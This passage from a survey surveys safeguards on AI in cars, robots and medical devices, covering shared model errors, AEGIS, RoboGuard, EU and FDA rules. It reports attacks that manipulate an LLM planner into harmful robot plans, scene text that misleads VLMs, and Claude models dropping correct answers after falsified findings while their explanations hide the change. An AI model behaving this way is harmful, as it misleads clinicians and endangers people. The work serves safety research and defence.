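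Choosing a model from another family may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used small classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

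This happened partly because the models erred so often that many of their errors would have overlapped by chance. The result may not carry over to rare failures. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, chance accounts for almost none of the overlap. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then prevent more than a quarter of their joint failures.

With three or more systems, correlations between pairs aren't enough to predict how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. That was more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate. A company with three driving systems would have to count directly how often all three fail together.

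Differences in design can still reduce shared errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. One small YOLO detector erred on about 19% of objects. When they paired it with another version of YOLO, both detectors erred on the same objects about 16% of the time. When they paired it with FCOS, which has a different design, that figure fell to about 8%.

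Five different detectors working from one image all erred on the same 4.4% of objects. One detector using five cameras spread over 1.2 metres erred in every view on 9.7%. Varying the detector design therefore helped more than varying the viewpoint in this test, the opposite of what Gottschalk and colleagues found. This is probably because the five cameras had almost the same view.

None of these studies measured how often a VLM and a car's perception stack miss the same object. A company could measure this by running both on ordinary trips and having people label the hazards that either one missed, plus a sample of scenes where neither reported anything.

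### Words in the scene

A VLM can read text in an image, so words on a sign, a poster or the side of a van may mislead it about what is happening. Lidar measures shapes and distances, which the words don't change. If such text leads the VLM to conclude that a lane is clear, the lidar can still detect a lorry stopped there. A rule that forbids the VLM to dismiss hazards then keeps the lorry on the hazard list.

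Lidar can't check what a sign means. If a sign's text leads the VLM to report a road closure that doesn't exist, a rule that lets the VLM add hazards will also let this error through. Every car in the fleet that passes the sign may stop or turn back. Waymo's decoder also receives lidar and radar data, which scene text can't alter, but how much weight it gives that data depends on its training.

### What a separate check still catches

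Systems that look for different things are more likely to make different errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combined two monitors for robots. One used statistics to detect erratic movement, and the other used a vision-language model (VLM) to judge whether the robot was making progress with its task. The statistical monitor caught 99% of the erratic failures in one task, and the VLM covered failures in which the robot moved smoothly but made no progress. Together they caught every failure in the test, though false alarms rose to 13%. The VLMs dated from 2024, so current ones might raise fewer false alarms.

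Proving that two systems' errors rarely overlap is much harder. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the two systems fail together less than once in a million cases. Testing them together would take about 3 million cases without a joint failure. If the company could assume that the systems fail independently, it would only have to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 cases, which takes about 3,700 error-free cases per system. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough to justify this shortcut takes about as much data as testing the combined system.

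Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to limit the estimated chance that both systems fail without assuming that their failures are independent. Their method applies when one system is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. Suppose a learned driving system fails once in 1,000 cases, and engineers are 99% confident that a simple stopping-distance check has no faults. For the remaining 1%, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the check fails whenever the learned system does. The chance that both fail is then at most 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000.

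Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also consider a check that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Nobody could be 99% confident that a VLM has no faults, so a second general model can't replace the simple check in this argument. The argument also requires that doubts about the two systems have different sources. Even a check with perfect logic needs correct measurements, so mud on the lidar could still make it fail.

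## Who has the last word in robots that take instructions in language?

Factory robots have long had a simple, separate check of the kind Littlewood and Rushby's argument relies on. A laser scanner, or a light curtain made of parallel beams, monitors the space around a robot arm. If something enters that space, the device signals a separate safety controller, which stops the arm. The task-planning software can't cancel the stop, whether it follows a fixed program or a language model's plan. The arm therefore stops even if a general model mistakes a person beside the arm for a coat on a stand.

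The scanner would also stop the arm for a real coat, because it detects only that something is there. That is acceptable in a factory cell that people rarely enter, but much less so for a robot that hands people tools or tidies a kitchen.

### What a safety-rated stop must do

In February 2025, ISO (2025) published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. The table shows four of the safety functions in Part 2, with default performance levels from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

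| Function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous functions of the machine | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that the protective devices control | PL d |
| Enabling function | Trigger a protective stop, for example when an operator releases a hand-held switch | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keep to the speed limit for the application, which is at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

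Performance levels (PL) limit how often a function may fail dangerously. PL c allows an average of fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and PL d allows fewer than one. The protective stop probably has the stricter level because people rely on it every time they approach the robot, whereas they use the emergency stop when something has already gone wrong.

The previous edition required safety functions in general to meet PL d with a Category 3 structure, in which no single fault may disable the function. Designers can now depart from a default level if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. Very weak robots usually need only PL b.

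Engineers can also override or mute a protective device under certain conditions, and Part 2 has clauses on both. Muting suspends the device automatically for a short time, for example while a conveyor carries a pallet through a light curtain. If a VLM decided whether the approaching object was a pallet, it could dismiss a hazard. That decision should stay with equipment that meets the same requirements as the stop.

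Even if nothing can cancel the stop, an instruction in language can give a robot a task that its risk assessment doesn't cover. ISO defines a robot application to include the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot. It contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. A risk assessment for handling tissues doesn't cover hot bolts, but a user can ask for either in one sentence. A general model that picks up the bolt doesn't override any safety function, but those functions are based on a risk assessment for a different task.

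This matters most for robots that work without fences. Some limit their force so that contact doesn't injure people, and ISO 10218-2 sets limits on force and pressure. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits are particularly important for sharp edges on tools or workpieces. An arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when holding a screwdriver. One remedy is to have a conventional program restrict the general model to objects and tasks that engineers have assessed.

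### When a robot can't just switch off

ISO wrote the standard for workplaces where the operators are adults and the public has little or no access. Part 2 excludes household and service robots and doesn't cover the hazards of an arm moving around on a mobile platform. A home robot that takes spoken instructions is therefore outside its scope.

A light curtain at the entrance to a robot cell can't protect people from a robot that leaves the cell. A mobile robot has to carry its protective sensors, and its own arm or load may block their view. The space the robot needs to stop also moves with it and grows with its speed.

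Humanoids also have to balance. RPTU, a German university, says in a project description that a humanoid without power would fall over uncontrollably. If a robot of height *L* toppled like a rigid, uniform rod, its head would hit the ground at √(3*gL*). For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 m/s, or 28 times the reduced-speed limit for an industrial arm. A real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and fall differently, but it could still injure anyone within reach.

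The alternative is for the robot to stop moving but stay powered and upright. The balancing software then becomes part of the safety function, along with the joint sensors, motors and battery. Standing still on two legs is complicated, but a Simplex design depends on a fallback simple enough to verify.

RPTU aims to build an AI-based safety system that detects people and assesses hazards from the robot's point of view, using VLAs to choose safe actions. This would place a general model inside the safety function, where engineers would need the strongest evidence that it is reliable. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues instead for combining diverse, cheaper sensors and validating the safety function as a whole. It also warns that legged industrial robots are arriving faster than safety standards for them are being published.

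### AEGIS lets a VLM's answer expire

AEGIS, an August 2026 safety layer for robot arms, uses a VLM to distinguish people from objects. It is unrelated to the AEGIS that passes control to a stronger policy and to the AEGIS collision-avoidance layer in *VLSA* (2025).

In the tests, a small arm carried an object across a table while a fixed camera looked for obstacles. A conventional program checked each movement command and kept the gripper a minimum distance from any obstacle it detected. The VLM influenced that distance only by counting the human hands in the picture. If it counted any, the arm stopped and waited; otherwise, the arm could go around the obstacle.

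An answer describes the scene at the moment the camera took the picture, and a hand may appear just afterwards. AEGIS therefore converts each answer into a belief *p*, between 0 and 1, that the obstacle is a person. As the answer ages, the belief returns to a cautious default *p*₀:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*e*^(−*λt*)

Here *p*₁ is the belief just after the answer, *t* is the answer's age, and *λ* determines how quickly it loses influence. The program then requires a distance from the obstacle's centre of

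*R* = *r* + *m* + *s* + *p*Δ + *b*,

where *r* is the obstacle's radius, *m* is a small clearance, *s* allows for movement during the system's reaction time, Δ is the extra distance for a person, and *b* is a fixed buffer. On the physical arm, Δ was 48 mm and *b* was 12 mm.

A confident "no hands" answer lowers the belief to about 0.04, which adds only 2 mm to the distance. If, for illustration, the default is 0.7 and the belief moves halfway towards it every second, the extra distance is 18 mm after one second and 26 mm after two. AEGIS sets the default above the level at which the arm stops, so if no new answer arrives while it is tracking an obstacle, the arm eventually stops and waits.

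The asymmetric rule would forbid the VLM to shorten the distance. AEGIS allows it, but only temporarily. As a "no hands" report ages, it gradually stops justifying a close approach. The aging of a "hand" report is never enough by itself to let the arm move again.

The researchers compared AEGIS with two simpler rules, one that treats every obstacle as a person and one that uses the latest answer however old it is. In a simplified simulation with an obstacle that stayed in the way, the first rule never completed the task and AEGIS always did. In another scenario, the obstacle changed from an object to a person between two answers. AEGIS was significantly safer than using the latest answer when neither had a buffer, but the difference disappeared when both had the same buffer. Treating everything as a person was safest in that scenario, because the person eventually left and there was no penalty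 for waiting.

The physical arm completed all six runs when it acted on the latest answer, but in one the gripper entered the area the camera had marked as a box. With AEGIS, the arm stayed clear of the box in all three runs and completed two. In the third, it stopped because the box was too close to the destination. The run in which the gripper entered the box area is weak evidence for AEGIS, because the camera had briefly lost track of the box and the arm had continued as if the path were clear. The camera also lost track of the box during the AEGIS runs, and three runs are too few to tell whether keeping a larger distance from the box would usually prevent the same error.

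The prototype had other weaknesses. The program treated an unreadable answer from the VLM as "no hands", when it should have stopped. The researchers proved that the gripper would keep a minimum distance under certain conditions, but those conditions would have required a buffer of 46 mm instead of 12 mm. The proof also covered only the gripper, and in simulation the forearm sometimes entered the protected zone.

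The VLM recognised the hand in all ten test pictures that contained one, but ten pictures are too few to rule out that it misses more than one hand in four. The researchers had also used the same pictures to choose the model and the question. They don't present AEGIS as a certified safety function.

### A language model that works only in advance

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use a language model only while they are designing the system. They asked it to interpret ISO 13849-1 as a senior functional safety expert would, and to identify the quantities that determine a safe distance. The resulting rule requires that

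*d* ≥ *vT* + 1.5*B*,

where *d* is the distance between person and robot, *v* is the highest speed at which they could approach each other, *T* is the time from taking an image to sending a safety signal, and *B* is the robot's maximum braking distance. Engineers must verify such a rule before the robot uses it.

The language model has no role once the robot is running. A small neural network finds people in the camera images, and a conventional program calculates how far away they are. The robot stops if someone is too close, slows down if they are a little further away, and otherwise runs at full speed.

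Two boards do this work independently and monitor each other's signals and power supply. If one fails, the other continues while the first restarts. In three test scenes, *T* averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. When the team introduced faults, the system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38.

Detecting a sensor fault took two seconds because the team had chosen a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than three metres in that time, so safety would depend on the other board still having a working camera. The second board doesn't help if the neural network fails to recognise a crouching worker, since both boards appear to run the same one. Huang and colleagues report how fast the network is but not how often it misses people.

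The distance rule may also be too lenient. *T* ends when the signal goes out, so the term 1.5*B* has to cover the distance both the robot and the person move while the robot brakes. Suppose an arm moving at 0.8 m/s takes half a second and 0.2 metres to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With a *T* of 58 milliseconds, the rule requires a distance of 0.44 metres. But the person walks 0.8 metres while the arm brakes, so the arm needs about 1.14 metres to stop before they meet.

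Redundant hardware would apply this rule promptly and reliably, but the arm could still hit someone. Engineers could catch the problem before installation by comparing the rule with ISO 10218-2, which has an annex on calculating separation distances. Being able to review the rule first is the main advantage of using the language model only at the design stage.

Huang and colleagues also tested software for recognising unusual objects and behaviour, but on a workstation instead of the two boards. They measured the chance that it would rate an abnormal example as more suspicious than a normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The software averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, but only 0.45 on one set of objects. These functions are far from ready to trigger a protective stop. The team describes the basic system as a path towards Category 3 and PL d, but does not claim certification.

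### RoboGuard checks the plan

A robot can also do harm by carrying out a harmful instruction correctly. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which is designed to prevent this by checking a language model's plans before the robot carries them out.

The designers first give RoboGuard general rules, such as not to harm anyone, and a description of the robot's possible actions. While the robot operates, its perception software keeps a map of nearby objects and places. A second language model applies the rules to this map. If the map contains a person and a doorway, for example, the model might write that the robot must never drive to the person and must always leave the doorway after going there.

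The model writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. A conventional program then checks the plan step by step, accepting it if it satisfies every rule and otherwise substituting one that does. RoboGuard doesn't give the rule-writing model the user's instructions, so someone who manipulates the planner can't manipulate the rules in the same way.

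In simulation, the unprotected planner produced harmful plans in 92.3% of trials when an attacker manipulated it. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard allowed all ten harmless test tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, it blocked all 35 harmful requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

The program guarantees only that the plan follows the rules the second model writes. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In one example without this reasoning, the model wrote no rule about the person and banned the robot from the doorway altogether. Both language models were GPT-4o, so a current model would probably write better rules.

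RoboGuard also depends on the robot's perception. In one physical test, someone instructed the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant rule and let the robot explore. Once the perception software added a person to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and blocked the collision. If the software had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule to block the collision. A rule about destinations doesn't limit the robot's speed, so RoboGuard can't replace a protective stop when someone steps in front of the robot.

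### What can the model change while the robot moves?

| System | The general model's job | What it can change during operation | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Decide whether a hand is present | The distance from an obstacle, and whether the arm waits | Distance formula and movement checks |
| LLM-guided safety agent | Help write the distance rule | Nothing | Engineers' review before use |
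| RoboGuard | Turn general rules into specific ones | Which plans the robot may carry out | The designers' general rules and a logic check |

A wrong answer in AEGIS usually matters only until the next answer, but that may be long enough to injure someone. A mistake in the safety agent's rule can affect every robot that uses the rule until somebody notices, although engineers have time to look for mistakes beforehand. RoboGuard writes new rules whenever the map changes, so nobody can review each one in advance.

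These approaches address different hazards, so a robot could combine them. An industrial arm might use RoboGuard to reject a harmful task and AEGIS to choose a path around a box, while a safety-rated scanner still triggered the protective stop. But the scanner would have to let the arm get as close to the box as AEGIS does, or the VLM's answer would make no practical difference.

### What European law requires

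The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), repeals the Machinery Directive. It requires an independent body to assess six categories of products, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.

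The test is therefore whether machine learning performs the safety function. A language model that only plans tasks, while a conventional scanner triggers the stop, would not fall into this category, but a VLM that determines the safe distance from a person, as in AEGIS, might.

The Regulation doesn't give an explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", and Intertek (2025) warns that the term may cover more than many technologists assume. If it covers only software that keeps learning after installation, it excludes a person detector that never changes. If it covers any behaviour learned from data, the same detector needs an independent assessment. A manufacturer that wants to use a learned detector for a protective stop would be wise to plan for that assessment.

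The EU's AI Act separately imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including some in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended both laws and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I to 2 August 2028.

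The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). The EU must add them to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2028. In principle, a robot maker will then need only one conformity assessment for the machine and its AI safety component. Until the EU adopts that act, a maker can't know exactly which AI requirements the assessment will include.

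## What changes when the device is medical?

A protective stop works for a factory robot because an arm that stands still rarely hurts anyone. Many medical devices have no such safe state. A patient whose insulin pump stops will become dangerously ill within hours, and one whose ventilator stops can die within minutes. Doctors may also learn only days later whether a reading was right, if they learn at all. A clinician usually makes the final decision, so the software has to influence the clinician before it can harm the patient.

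### Caution can point in two directions

When a general model reports a hazard that the perception stack didn't, a car usually slows down. In a hospital, such a report may lead to treatment, which can also do harm, so reporting a hazard isn't always the cautious choice. For example, doctors usually treat a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, with drugs that reduce clotting. A patient may die if the software dismisses a real clot, but a false report may cause bleeding from a drug the patient didn't need.

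The asymmetric rule, which lets a general model add hazards but not dismiss them, therefore works only where an added finding leads to further review. A false alarm that sends a scan to a second radiologist adds a few minutes. If the alarm starts a treatment, the calculation of expected harm has to include the harm the treatment can do.

If a general model can dismiss a specialised detector's alarms, bleeds on brain scans could be missed. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 examinations for bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists and three detectors all found 3,517 of them clear. Experts reviewed the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds. The detectors had flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed, and the second radiologist also missed eight of those. A general model that cancelled every alarm the first radiologist disagreed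 with would have dismissed all 24, or 14% of the confirmed bleeds.

### The truth may come late, or never

The brain-scan comparison has a gap that is common in medicine. Nobody reviewed the 3,517 scans that all five readers had called clear, so the count leaves out any bleed they all missed. By contrast, a driver who mistakes a rock for a plastic bag and hits it discovers the error immediately.

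Later scans can help show whether an override was right, but they are hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an embolism detector approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When a radiologist overrode the detector to diagnose an embolism it hadn't found, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the detector agreed in 54% of those follow-up scans that there was no embolism. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment. The follow-up scan looks the same either way, so it can't by itself show which overrides were mistaken.

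### When a general model receives a narrow tool's result

Several groups have built agents in which a general model calls specialised imaging software and then gives a diagnosis. The model both uses the software's output and assesses whether it is correct, so it can override a correct result or accept a wrong one.

Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*. They gave an open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, 400 photographs of the back of the eye and asked whether each eye had glaucoma. Three segmentation programs outlined the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre. Each program then reported the cup's height as a fraction of the disc's, because a large cup suggests glaucoma.

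When the VLM received all three measurements, it gave wrong answers in 178 cases that it had got right from the photograph alone. Its accuracy was 83% when all three measurements were correct, 61% when one was wrong, and below 50% when more than one was wrong. Balanced accuracy, the usual summary score, fell only from 0.636 to 0.627. It weights diseased and healthy eyes equally, so presumably gains in the smaller group offset a much greater number of losses in the larger one.

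The team then added a checker, a second copy of the VLM that compared each measurement with the photograph and decided whether to pass it on. The checker had no access to the first copy's tentative answer, so it couldn't favour measurements that agreed with that answer.

| Checker's decision | Eyes with glaucoma | Healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct measurement | 13% | 24% |
| Accepted a wrong measurement | 19% | 22% |

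Balanced accuracy rose to 0.730. The checker was useful despite these error rates because the segmentation programs were so often wrong. If a tool were right 99% of the time, a checker that discarded 13% to 24% of its correct results would discard far more good measurements than bad ones. On chest X-rays, where most tool results were useful, passing on every result gave a balanced accuracy of 0.821, and the checker raised it only to 0.837.

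Choosing between two tools that disagree is also difficult. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) gave an agent two medical VLMs as tools and 618 multiple-choice questions about medical images, mostly chest X-rays. When the tools disagreed and one was right, untrained methods of combining them picked the right one 47% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. An agent that had learned from practice which tool to trust on which kind of question did so 64% of the time.

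Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained an agent to arbitrate among six chest X-ray tools. It averaged 82.2% accuracy across six image collections, against 77.6% for a majority vote and 74.7% for the best single tool. In training, the agent received a small bonus for being right when the majority was wrong and an equal penalty for being wrong when the majority was right. A hospital that considered a missed pneumonia much worse than a false alarm would need a bonus and penalty of different sizes. Average accuracy also doesn't distinguish cases where the agent wrongly overrode the majority from cases where it should have overridden the majority but didn't.

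### A false finding changes the model's mind

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested whether models would give up answers they had already got right. Four of Anthropic's Claude models answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model then received a false finding, which in one version came from an analysis tool the model could call and in the other was a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

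| Model | Correct at first | Gave up the answer after the tool's finding | Gave up the answer after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so its apparent resistance to being misled may only mean that it ignored the tool. A model that ignores the tool would also ignore a correct result that should change its answer. Sonnet 5's figure overstates its resistance because it called the tool in only eight of the 15 cases, and in the other seven it saw no finding that could mislead it.

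The contrast between the tool and the radiologist isn't a clean test of authority, because the model requested the tool's finding and received it as structured data, while the radiologist's came unrequested, as prose. With so few cases, only the large differences mean much. Still, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) also find that text can outweigh images. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, they report that VLMs reading chest X-rays relied too much on text and were swayed even by irrelevant reports.

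The models' explanations hid most of the reversals. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally domed. After the false report, it described the same diaphragm as having lost its dome and cited the image as evidence. A doctor who read only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model had changed its answer.

These experiments are the closest evidence about a general model overruling a narrow classifier, but none used a classifier cleared as a medical device. Zhang's tools were research programs for outlining objects, Huai's were VLMs, and Roy's was a fictional tool designed to give false answers. A cleared detector would probably be wrong less often, so rejecting its output would more likely be a mistake.

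### The clinician as arbiter

In most hospitals, a clinician makes the final decision and can overrule both the narrow tool and the general model. Clinicians have information that neither system has, such as how the patient looks and what happened last time. But seeing the software's answer changes their judgement.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that physicians gave with and without a language model. Physicians adopted the model's correct advice 64% of the time when they were wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice 65% of the time when they were right. With a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. A general model that explains, with references, why a detector's alarm is false could therefore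 be very persuasive even when the model is wrong.

Agreement with a wrong answer doesn't always mean the software caused the error. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and their final diagnosis matched it in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without assistance, so only 12 were changes from right to wrong. Across all the readings, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right.

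Reliance also changes over time. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study at first rejected 30% of the embolisms the detector reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when the detector was reliable, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, so the second explanation is hard to rule out, although patient mortality didn't change. A hospital could find out more by having clinicians record their own reading of some scans before they see the software's.

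### Insulin pumps and the limits on an adviser

Some devices act without waiting for a clinician. An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a control program that adjusts the dose every few minutes.

Suppose a user needs one unit of insulin an hour to keep their glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. Two extra units would eventually bring a reading of 120 down to about 20, far below the 54 that doctors consider seriously low. Four hours without insulin would raise the reading by about 200 once earlier doses had worn off. Stopping the pump for half an hour is therefore a good response to falling glucose, but leaving it off all night would be a bad one.

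Control-IQ, Tandem's control program for insulin pumps, suspends background insulin if it predicts a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL within the next 30 minutes. If the sensor's readings stop for 20 minutes, the program returns to the background rate stored in the user's settings. That rate is a much weaker fallback than a car's brakes, because it's a dose chosen for one person and can become wrong if that person is ill or exercises.

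Nobody can take insulin back out of the body, so the program also has to count the doses that haven't finished working. A simple limit on any new dose *u* is

*u* ≤ (*G* − 70)/*S* − *I*,

where *G* is the current reading, *S* is the drop that one unit causes, and *I* is the extra insulin still to act. With a reading of 220, an *S* of 50 and 1.5 units still to act, the most the program could give is 1.5 units. If a general model recommended four, the pump would deliver 1.5.

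A general model might be most useful before a meal. It could estimate the carbohydrate in a photograph of the plate, which the sensor can't detect until the food reaches the blood. But the limit above would be too strict for this use. At a reading of 120 it allows one unit, and a person about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate might need six. If engineers relax the limit for meals and the model estimates 60 grams when the plate holds 30, the pump gives three units too many, enough to be life-threatening. The program could instead deliver part of the dose at once and the rest as the glucose rises. This limits the harm from a bad estimate, but glucose peaks higher after a good one.

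Dose limits don't cover everything an adviser can do. In 2024, the FDA announced a recall of an iPhone app that worked with Tandem's t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The recall notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths. The app wasn't a general-purpose model, but the same could happen with any software that shares a battery or a radio with the pump.

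A lost confirmation can be dangerous too. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on simulated patient records. In 60 cases, an agent added an entry successfully but received an error suggesting that the addition might have failed. With a rule that retried after an error, one model created 51 duplicates. MedGuard, a layer between the agent and the records, compared the records before and after the attempt, and there were no duplicates. But when the new entry took a while to appear, all four models tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 cases. A duplicate dose of insulin would be far more serious than a duplicate entry, so the pump itself should keep count of what it has delivered.

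### Ventilators

On a ventilator, the clinician sets a maximum pressure, and the machine ends the breath if the pressure reaches it. If a patient who normally triggers each breath stops breathing, the machine starts backup breaths after a set interval. A general-purpose model could be limited to recommending settings within a range the clinician had approved, with both protections still active.

Oxygen is harder to limit. If the sensor that measures oxygen in the patient's blood falls off, a controller can't safely switch the patient to ordinary air. Pure oxygen is usually the safer choice for a few minutes, but over days it can damage the lungs, and in premature babies too much oxygen can damage the eyes. The controller might hold the last setting and call a nurse, but that is reasonable only if a nurse can come, and no proof about the software can cover the hospital's staffing.

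### A surgical robot that corrects itself

*SRT-H: A hierarchical framework for autonomous surgery via language-conditioned imitation learning* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a surgical robot system in which one learned policy corrects another in words. The robot carries out part of a gallbladder removal, in which it clips a duct and an artery and then cuts them.

The high-level policy uses the camera images to choose an instruction, such as to grab the gallbladder. The low-level policy turns the images and the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. If the high-level policy classifies an arm's movement as wrong, it replaces the instruction with a correction, such as to move the left arm to the left. A surgeon can give the same kinds of instruction by voice.

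The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders it hadn't encountered in training, without human help. It took longer than a surgeon would have. The team found that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from its mistakes. That finding is the strongest evidence in medicine for letting a language-level policy overrule a lower one.

This evidence is limited, however. The gallbladders had been removed from the animals, so the tissue didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly a third. Nor was the high-level policy a general model. The team trained both policies on demonstrations of the same operation, so the two could make the same mistakes. If both mistook the artery for the duct, the high-level policy would have no basis for issuing a correction.

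The low-level policy also had no certified safety function for the high-level policy to overrule. A robot that froze with an artery half cut would leave a living patient bleeding, so its fallback would have to be a surgeon ready to take over at once.

### What the FDA has said so far

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most of the 1,450 came through a route for moderate-risk devices, where the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In March 2026, the FDA gave a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but isn't permission to sell. Because no authorised generative device is in use, reports of device failures are a poor guide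 to how often a general model would wrongly overrule a cleared device.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. Comments were due by 19 October.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests rating each function on two scales, one for what the software does and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The first scale runs from giving information, such as a risk score, to acting alone, such as prescribing a drug (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). On this scale, a general model that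 shows a radiologist a second opinion would rank well below one that deletes a detector's alarm before the radiologist sees it.

The FDA describes an approach to testing before sale that is loosely modelled on how physicians train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It also asks for views on whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard when it takes a long time to find out whether a result was correct, because a model could reject correct results for months before anyone noticed.

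Changes after clearance are a particular problem for general models. The FDA already lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. But a device built on another company's general model may change when that company updates the model. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, and that the agency is asking how makers could detect such updates. A new version could reject the cleared classifier's correct results more often, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

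The FDA's 2023 final guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from measurements of the patient. It addresses fallback modes and the risk that users will trust the automation too much. A general model that changed the controller's target or limits would become part of what the maker has to justify, while one that only advised a nurse could stay outside the control loop.

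### Utah widens an AI's authority in stages

Utah is testing how to give medical software more authority in stages. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made through the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

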